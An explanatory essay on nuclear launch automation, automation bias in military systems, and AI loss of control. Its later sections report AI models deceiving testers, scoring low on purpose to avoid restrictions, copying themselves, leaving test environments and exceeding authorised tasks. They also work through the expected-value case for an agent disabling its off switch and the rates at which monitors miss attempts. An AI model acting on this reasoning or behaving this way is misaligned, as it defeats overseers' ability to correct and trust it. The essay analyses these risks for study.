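1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, sends a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it allows the station to act on its own.
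2. Devices at the station watch for a break in communications with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If they register both, the equipment composes a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. The rockets launch themselves and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, broadcast the order directly to the nuclear missiles, which fire without any action by local crews.

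Blair wrote that a small team at the station had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two missiles that the Soviet Union fired 40 minutes apart. Blair explained that the first was a command rocket, which relayed a launch order to the second. There is good evidence for the relay, but historians still dispute how the system would be triggered.

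Viktor Surikov, a senior Soviet missile engineer, said in a September 1993 interview that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger. Its seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The director of his institute and the party secretary for military industry approved it. Marshal Akhromeev, who became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, then rejected it on the advice of General Korobushin, and the trigger "was never realized". *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, summarizes the interview.

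Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report conflicting accounts of an automatic trigger. General Danilevich agreed with Surikov that the Soviet Union had abandoned the idea because it considered such systems too dangerous and unreliable. But several other interviewees said that it had deployed one, to be switched on only in a crisis. According to a note in the record of Surikov's interview, Korobushin, who supposedly had the trigger stopped, had himself told the interviewer about the system some months earlier.

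Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that Soviet leaders had second thoughts about full automation and built a semi-automatic system, which left the outcome to three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) also describes three officers who were to launch the command rockets. They may well be Blair's "small team", in which case the accounts differ less over the machinery than over whether the officers had a real choice. If the officers were free to refuse, Perimeter delegated the launch decision to them and would have relayed it very quickly. But if they had orders to complete a checklist whenever the conditions were met, the system was close to automatic even without Surikov's trigger. To settle this, historians would need the officers' orders or testimony from people who served in the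 bunker, since a test flight cannot show whether the officers could refuse.

Perimeter's present state is also uncertain. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise it. Hoffman says it still exists, but others say only that some form of it may still be active.

### Why give up control?

Soviet planners had a reason to consider such a system. Almost all the officials in the Pentagon study believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. Surikov said that truly knowledgeable leaders did not trust their missiles and communications to survive an attack and respond effectively. A government in that position can strike first, launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, or find a way to retaliate after its leaders are dead. Perimeter provided the third option. It might also have made a false alarm less dangerous, because leaders who are sure of retaliation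 have less reason to fire before they know what is happening.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which made it much less useful as a threat. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Valery Yarynich, who shared details of the system with Blair in the early 1990s, thought the secrecy was "utter stupidity" because Perimeter could deter only an adversary who knew about it. The owner of Schelling's black box, by contrast, had to show everyone that he couldn't stop the wheel.

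People under pressure seem to find automation attractive. In a wargame run by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, some players who feared that their command system would collapse delegated launch authority to officers at the missile sites. In many games, players wanted to automate launch completely. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* adds that the game was designed to be short and stressful, and that players rarely said how the automation would work. A real government would also hear from the engineers who had to build it.

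A government that uses an automatic launch system gives up control on purpose and for a reason, since people have to design the system, build it, switch it on and leave any override alone. But the government may lose more control than it meant to. The two conditions in Blair's account are not independent, because a nuclear explosion can itself disrupt communications. A single weapon that went off near Moscow by accident might satisfy both while the General Staff was alive and trying to get through. Perimeter would then have worked as its designers intended, and the leaders would have lost the ability to stop a war they had not chosen.

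### An experiment on automated threats

An automated system might also help a government win a confrontation. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz start from Schelling's problem of how to make a suicidal threat believable. A computer will carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless somebody programs it to take them into account, so a leader who hands it the launch decision should be more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in Britain and first released the results as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025).

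Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch, while in the other, AI systems would make it, launching automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

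The first study, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 members of the British public to versions of the story. Compared with those who read about the ordinary threat, those who read about the automated one gave a 12.3-percentage-point higher estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing it (20 per cent, against 10.9 per cent). Automation raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. It did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia, or their views on military spending and nuclear disarmament, so the threat seemed to have fewer drawbacks for Putin than the researchers had expected.

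Even so, 42 to 47 per cent of the respondents supported crossing the line. The researchers suggest that many thought Russia was bluffing, and that NATO's commitment to defend Estonia also influenced them.

In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people and removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might have an override. Participants again found the automated threat more believable. The effect on support for crossing the line was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

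In the third study, in October 2024, 117 members of Parliament responded to both versions in random order. Support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower under the automated threat, a net difference of about ten MPs. But the MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, and did not think an accident was significantly more likely with automation. This fits poorly with the theory that automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that an unprecedented danger would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The study did not test either explanation.

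The results give some support to the idea that automated threats can work, but they probably overstate what a real government would gain. Respondents were told as fact that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to convince its opponent. Even after a demonstration, the opponent could suspect a hidden off switch. The MPs also read both versions, which made the contrast obvious. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems and conclude that the MPs' answers on credibility make the incentive to build one "somewhat limited".

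An article in War on the Rocks points out that a dead hand could also serve aggression. Lowther and McGiffin wanted one to deter a nuclear attack on the United States, but in the experiment Russia uses one to keep territory it has conquered.

### Where unintended goals would matter

None of these dangers requires a misaligned AI. A false alarm is a malfunction, and delegated launch authority is exercised by a human officer. The Russian system that Schwartz and Horowitz imagine does exactly what Putin announced. They list system failure, hacking, excessive speed and too much trust in computers among the dangers of automation. For the last, they cite, among other works, Andrew Lohn and Edward Geist's 2018 RAND paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* The computer in Schwartz and Horowitz's theory is frightening because it acts without regard for the consequences,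 which is different from having a goal its makers did not intend.

Unintended goals would do most harm in assessment and advice, where people rely on a system's account of events they cannot see. If developers heavily reward a warning system for never missing an attack, it might learn to do whatever gets an alert past human reviewers. It might present weak evidence as strong, or leave out any reading that conflicted with the alert. A second sensor or a sceptical officer has a fair chance of catching the errors an ordinary fault produces, because those errors don't depend on who is checking. This system's errors would be harder to catch because it would have learned which ones reviewers accept. It might also behave well in every exercise, if it could tell an exercise from a real alert. It would not need launch authority to do this harm, because the president would give the order.

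The rule-based software that now identifies missile launches is far too limited to do any of this. More general systems might be able to, but Mishra and Reiner deliberately left them out of their primer, which they wrote for an April 2025 workshop on narrow AI. They said that more advanced systems had real implications for NC3 but were not the workshop's subject. The omission does not mean that they dismissed the danger or were unaware of it. The reviewers they thank include the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known mainly for its warnings about misaligned AI.

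## Automation bias: people in charge who defer to the machine

A system that only warns or advises can still determine what happens if its users nearly always accept its advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains that it can take two forms: errors of commission, in which an operator acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which an operator fails to act because the machine raised no alert.

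Complacency often occurs together with automation bias, but it is a different failing. A complacent operator has stopped watching. Suppose a radar screen labels an airliner as an attacking aircraft. An operator who misses the label because he is looking at his phone is complacent. He shows automation bias if he sees the label, notices that the aircraft is climbing along a civilian route, and fires anyway because he trusts the label.

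Following a machine is often sensible. If the software identifies 95 aircraft in 100 correctly and the operator only 80, he will usually do better by accepting its answer, unless he has information about this aircraft that the software lacks. He is biased if he would accept the recommendation even with good evidence against it. An observer can't tell this from a single approval, because an unbiased operator might have approved it too.

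### Approval without judgement

A rule that a person must approve each attack assumes that the person's decision depends on the evidence. If an officer would approve whatever the machine proposed, he still has the authority and will probably get the blame, but the machine's output determines which attacks happen, just as it would if he weren't there.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the US Army came close to this with the Patriot, a highly automated system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on air defence for more than 35 years. American policy required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In practice, he writes, officials would say a system met the requirement even if there was little more than "a warm body" at the control station. He concludes that an automated system with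 a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

The work itself makes good supervision difficult. In 2004 a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to make crews vigilant at the right moment in a job that consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". More accurate machines may make supervision even harder, because they give operators little practice at noticing errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

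A heavier workload also leaves less time for judgement. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using an AI targeting system called Maven, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. American forces have since reportedly used Maven extensively against Iran. If twenty people approve as many targets as 2,000 did, they are unlikely to examine each one as closely.

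An advisory system can therefore influence a lethal decision without carrying it out. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" do not reflect how these systems behave in practice. They want stricter oversight to cover AI that advises on lethal force, even when a person makes the final decision.

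### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

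The inquiry noted that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system". If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame", and the inquiry found many contributing factors besides this apparent automation bias. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because the programmers had based them on missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew knew little about what else was in the air.

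The crew accepted a wrong label, but they had hardly any evidence against it, and the Army had taught them to accept such labels. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this from individual bias. If an organisation tells people, through its procedures, to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies in decisions made higher up. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but they would have been risking their lives on the chance that the computer was wrong.

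Before the second shootdown, of a US Navy F-18, commanders had kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the F-18.

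The director's case is weaker evidence for automation bias than the Tornado case because he had not deferred to a recommendation to fire. He either did not know what his order would do or forgot it under pressure. His case shows that an organisation can add a human check and still lose control because the person doing the checking misunderstands the machine.

Hawley nevertheless sees the Army's naive trust in automation as a common cause. He had warned about it in a 1992 paper, but after the Gulf War of 1991 the Army reduced both the training and the experience of its Patriot crews. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and recommended more operator control, though it cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Ding (2024) puts more weight on choices that procurement officials and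 contractors made while developing the software. If he is right, teaching crews to be more sceptical would only partly solve the problem.

### When most alarms are false

Because nearly everything in the sky was friendly, even a small chance of mistaking a friend for an enemy could account for a large share of the Patriot's shots. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but by Hawley's count they were also two of the Patriot's eleven engagements.

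The same problem is worse for nuclear warning, because attacks are so rare. Suppose that a warning system catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days, and that an attack comes on one day in 100,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, we should expect one attack and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is genuine is

(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098,

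or about 1 per cent. An officer who has heard that the system is "99 per cent accurate" may easily take this to mean that an alarm is 99 per cent certain.

The result depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. In a crisis between the two countries, if the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100, the same alarm is genuine about 91 per cent of the time. On an ordinary day, when the first alarm raises the probability of an attack to only 1 per cent, a second alarm from an independent system with the same error rates would raise it to about 91 per cent. The sensors don't measure how likely an attack was before the alarm. Someone has to judge that from the political situation, and an officer who simply accepts the alarm leaves this judgement out.

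Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly dismissed a missile warning in 1983, faced this problem. Just after midnight on 26 September that year, as *Army of None* recounts, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Three weeks earlier the Soviet military had shot down an airliner, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for American retaliation. An attack may therefore have seemed much more likely than in calmer times, when a false alarm would have been the more probable explanation.

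Petrov's decision shows that a person can reject a machine's warning even when the stakes are enormous, but it is weak evidence of how many other officers would have done the same. It isn't clear evidence of good judgement either, because an officer who distrusted every computer would have made the same choice. We also can't infer that accepting the warning would have led to nuclear war, since people above Petrov would still have had to believe it and decide to retaliate.

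### Measuring how far people defer

Case histories can't show how common automation bias is. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

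In most rounds, participants then received advice they could accept or ignore. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still going through that process. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and recorded whether participants switched their answer.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent predicted chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. On their account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and those who know more are better at judging when to rely on it.

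The curve is only indirect evidence of automation bias, because switching is not necessarily a mistake. The advice was often right, and participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. The right-hand end of the curve also represents few people, because only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. A more useful result is that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose with AI background, from about half to nearly 70 per cent.

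In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. This time they measured errors directly, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent, counting rounds in which the AI was right. In a statistical model, the estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

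This is encouraging for armed forces, but it isn't clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training helped, though they say they can't prove it. The public had also taken the test three years earlier, before ChatGPT was widely known, and AI background had no significant effect in the statistical model. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. The researchers see this as a sign of well-judged trust, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A manufacturer's assurances could mislead a real officer in the same way.

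Neither experiment tested omission errors or put anyone in danger. The advice also did not come from a language model, which can give a paragraph of plausible reasons along with its answer. Those reasons might make the advice harder for an officer to reject than a bare "friend" or "enemy", or they might make it easier to check.

### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than they are. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Ding counts this shootdown too among the accidents in which software development choices played a central part, so how much the crew's distrust was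 to blame is disputed.

Kahn and colleagues report that aversion was far more common than automation bias in their experiment. They classed 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's as rejections of correct AI advice. These figures are probably much too high. The study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and its 516 rounds are close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. So the "rejections" seem to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed. The researchers warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

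Even so, teaching crews to distrust their equipment in general would be the wrong response to the Patriot accidents. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for crews to work out each interception themselves. Crews need a way to tell when the system is likely to be wrong, and Hawley reports that since 2003 the Army has taught trainees to question the Patriot's classifications.

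This can expose a fault, because the track's speed or height may not fit the label on the screen. It would be less useful with a misaligned adviser, like the warning system imagined earlier that had learned what its reviewers accept. A hurried officer could defer to a faulty system or a misaligned one for the same reasons, and might be unable to tell from the screen which one he was using.

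## Loss of control to AI systems with unintended goals

If a misaligned AI adviser misled a military officer, someone in authority could still switch it off once they found out. When writers on AI safety speak of loss of control, they usually mean that people could not switch the system off, or could do so only by accepting enormous losses. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) traces this fear, which also dates from the Cold War, to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual task and design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The report's publisher, a think tank called the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), covered the danger of military escalation separately, in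 Mishra and Reiner's primer on AI in nuclear command.

### What counts as losing control

Several later works start from the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired this scientific review, and 96 experts contributed to it. In its definition of a loss-of-control scenario, nobody controls at least one general-purpose AI system any longer, and people have no obvious way to get control back. General-purpose systems can do many kinds of tasks. Control means being able to oversee a system and to adjust or stop it if it behaves in unwanted ways.

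In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the recovery condition to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The new wording covers a case that the old one arguably left out, in which people could stop a runaway system only by shutting down most of the world's rented computers for a week. They would have a clear path to regaining control, but a ruinous one. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts scenarios first by whether recovery would be extremely costly or impossible. He argues that scenarios where recovery is impossible call for immediate investment in limiting what an AI could attack, presumably because no response would work afterwards.

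Two other definitions are less demanding. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". It does not require the loss to be lasting. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say control is lost when an AI system "diverges from authorized constraints" so far that its operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". Elsewhere in their report, they instead describe the operator as unable to "revert the system to a previous safe state".

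These differences in wording can change whether an incident counts as loss of control. Suppose the agent that deleted fault reports this time stops as soon as its operators tell it to, but the reports are gone for good and customers have already suffered serious harm. Somani and colleagues would probably call this loss of control, because oversight failed. It doesn't count under either edition of the Safety Report, because the operators regained control easily. It arguably counts under IST's first wording, because nobody can reverse the harm, but arguably not under the second, because the operators can restore an earlier version of the agent.

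None of these definitions requires the system to resist its operators. But Bengio and colleagues limit their 2026 chapter to severe cases in which AI systems use advanced capabilities to undermine oversight, so the chapter covers a narrower risk than its definition does.

Some definitions are much broader. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, a US Senate bill of September 2025 would define loss of control to include a system that operates beyond its intended scope, or that behaves unpredictably in ways harmful to humanity. The European Union's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control in terms of setting and achieving goals, and concludes that people can lose some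 of it to AI far less capable than superintelligence.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, quote a policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date". They note that it technically covers both a chatbot that bypasses one of its restrictions and a superintelligent agent that gathers resources worldwide. Like Stix and colleagues, they treat loss of control as a matter of degree. IST's warning levels range from 0, for normal operation, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Only the top of that scale comes close to the Safety Report's sense of the term.

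### Passive and active loss

Bengio distinguishes two ways people could lose control. In *passive* loss of control, they hand important decisions to AI systems and stop meaningfully overseeing them. The decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque to check, or people may trust the systems so much that they don't try. In *active* loss of control, the system itself undermines human control, for example by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down.

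The idea of passive loss draws partly on research into automation bias, so an officer who approves whatever his software proposes could be a small example of it. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, describes a gradual loss of human agency that might feel like convenience and have no "clear, dramatic moment". Because the systems involved may be doing just what their makers intended, passive loss doesn't by itself meet the definition of misaligned-AI loss of control. Bengio notes that researchers have studied passive loss very little.

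Tkeshelashvili and colleagues similarly distinguish losing control *to* AI, as people gradually give up decisions, from losing control *of* AI, when a system gets past its safety measures. They compare this with the Soviet Union, whose citizens ceded property and free speech to the party. The political system then developed in ways that nobody fully controlled, and its leaders maintained it mainly for its own sake.

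Someone could deliberately cause an active loss of control by instructing a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later orders, either to do harm or because they believe AI should replace humanity. Bengio found limited evidence about how many people would want to do this. Most discussions focus on misaligned systems, which would undermine control without being told to.

### From training to a system nobody can stop

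The argument that this could happen has five steps:

1. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend.
2. People give capable systems wide access to computers and other resources.
3. Whatever its goal, a system will often do better if it stays in operation and gains resources.
4. Oversight can fail to reveal that a system is working against its operators.
5. Past some point, people can't recover control.

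During training, developers of a general-purpose system reward outputs that get good ratings, rather than writing a goal directly into the system. The ratings may not match what the developers want, a problem researchers call goal misspecification. In one experiment that Bengio describes, people had too little time to judge an AI system's summaries properly, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less true, some of them with invented quotations.

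A system can also learn an unintended goal from correct feedback, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. For example, researchers trained an AI to play a video game by rewarding it for picking up a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the AI ignored it and went to the old location.

A sceptic can reply that misaligned goals are an ordinary engineering fault that developers can reduce with effort. Human feedback has substantially reduced some kinds of misalignment, such as offensive outputs, and systems usually generalise better after seeing a wider range of examples. Bengio also found little evidence that misgeneralisation is a major cause of misalignment in today's general-purpose systems.

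But a system that can tell when someone is watching may be harder to correct. Bengio compares it to a dog that gets told off for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off only while its owner is at home, so it looks well trained to the owner. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained language models to behave deceptively and then gave them extensive safety training. The deceptive behaviour survived, and in some cases the models became better at hiding it. These experiments are good evidence that standard methods can fail to remove a hidden fault. They reveal little about how often training would produce one by accident, because the researchers had put it there.

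The step about access is partly a prediction about what businesses will do. Bengio says in *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that AI agents can now work for hours or days with login credentials and internet access. How much harm an agent could do depends on what it is connected to. An agent that can rent computers, for example, has more opportunities to cause harm than a customer-service chatbot.

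People decide what AI systems are connected to, so they could keep them away from power grids and banks even if nobody ever learned how to train AI to have the right goals. Such limits take time and money and make agents less useful, so a company under pressure from competitors may loosen them. This is plausible as a general tendency, but it doesn't show that a misaligned system would get access to anything critical.

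An AI system could try to prevent its operators from switching it off without caring about its own survival, because it can't finish its task once it is off. As one researcher quoted by Bengio put it, "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." Suppose an agent would finish its task 90 per cent of the time if left alone, but there is a 20 per cent chance that its operators will stop it first. Its chance of finishing is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it could disable its off switch without anyone noticing, the chance would be 0.9, so a system that simply chose the plan most likely to finish the task would disable the switch.

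If the operators catch an attempt to disable the switch with probability *q* and then shut the agent down, the agent's chance of finishing after an attempt is (1 − *q*) × 0.9. This exceeds 0.72 only if *q* is below 0.2. An agent that expected its operators to catch it more often than that would do better to leave the switch alone.

Some mathematical models suggest that most of the goals a sufficiently capable system might acquire would give it a reason to evade control. For example, suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying in operation lets the system choose among nine others. If a goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, shutdown comes first only one time in ten. But Bengio points out that some of the key models falsely assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely. There are far more ways to pile up bricks than to build a house with them, yet builders regularly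 produce houses. It is also unclear what it means for a language model to have a goal, and researchers can't observe one directly.

Lacking a will of its own doesn't by itself make an AI system safe or unmanageable, though some people argue that a machine without one can always be managed. The agent with the off switch has no will or fear of death, only a rule for choosing plans. Bengio and colleagues likewise define deception and similar capabilities by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious.

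The objection works better as design advice. A system that only makes predictions, without planning towards a goal, has no reason to resist being switched off. Bengio and colleagues describe research on such systems, which might also be used to monitor less trustworthy ones. But companies are investing heavily in agents, so the advice will help only if enough of them follow it.

Other sceptics accept that a system might behave badly but expect monitoring to catch it in time. Some evidence supports this view. In laboratory studies, models that tried to evade oversight typically failed in basic ways, or researchers detected them. AI can also help people monitor other AI.

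Researchers can count only the attempts that someone noticed. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now often recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Penalising such behaviour during training reduced it but did not eliminate it, and sometimes taught models to produce outputs that the monitors missed.

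Even a good monitor will miss something eventually. If it catches 99 per cent of attempts and there are 100 independent attempts, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. But it will also have caught about 99 of them, and the operators would have to be very careless to carry on as before. Monitoring is therefore much more reassuring against frequent, clumsy attempts than against a system that waits for an opportunity, or against a fault that every monitor overlooks for the same reason.

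If the monitors fail, people might still recover control by disconnecting computers or blocking accounts. The 2026 Safety Report found that models could not reliably do everything needed to copy themselves and keep running, such as passing the identity checks for renting computers. But in at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own files to another server. Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary cybersecurity tools may be insufficient, and that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

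Even permanent loss of control might not be a catastrophe. Bengio notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. A capable agent might adapt in ways that a virus can't, but researchers have described only in broad outline how loss of control would lead to disaster.

Because each step depends on the earlier ones, small differences in confidence compound. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the previous ones hold, should give all five about a 33 per cent chance. At 50 per cent for each step, the figure is about 3 per cent. This may help explain why some experts regard loss of control as implausible and others as likely enough to demand attention. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority.

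None of the five steps involves a war, a weapon or a rival state. Competition between companies or countries can make people less careful, but the argument applies equally to a single company in a world at peace. IST's report shows the difference because its method comes from military intelligence. During the Cold War, American analysts used lists of indicators to warn of missile launches and troop deployments. IST's list for AI has seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. All seven describe the behaviour of an AI system, which may belong to the people watching it.

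### The evidence by autumn 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but researchers had told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". Agents still failed on longer tasks, although the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

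This assessment's description of the worrying behaviour as something seen mainly in laboratories soon became out of date. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists several later cases in which OpenAI's agents left their test environments and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face in July.

AI developers also rate the risk from their own models. Anthropic (2026) said in May that catastrophic risks from deploying Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the company's account of how it tested the model, rated its alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. It compared the model with Claude Fable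 5, which is at least as capable overall and which Anthropic had also rated as very low risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, gives Anthropic's rating for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", so the estimated risk can evidently rise while the rating stays "very low".

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows what such a rating can be based on. It makes three main claims: experience with earlier models and the incentives in training support prior expectations about the model, tests found no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and the model was unable to undermine those tests. One reason for the last claim is that the model was not very reliable on complex tasks. This reason will weaken as models improve, so developers will need other evidence that a model isn't misleading its testers. Bengio also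 warns that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems, which makes independent testing especially valuable.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking for instructions.

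Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports another improvement in the model, which was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. This is close to the off-switch problem. An agent rewarded for persistence in training may treat a limit set by the user as one more obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have pursued the tasks people gave it while disregarding some of the limits they wanted it to respect. This is a modest form of misalignment, and these accounts do not suggest that the model had a secret long-term aim.

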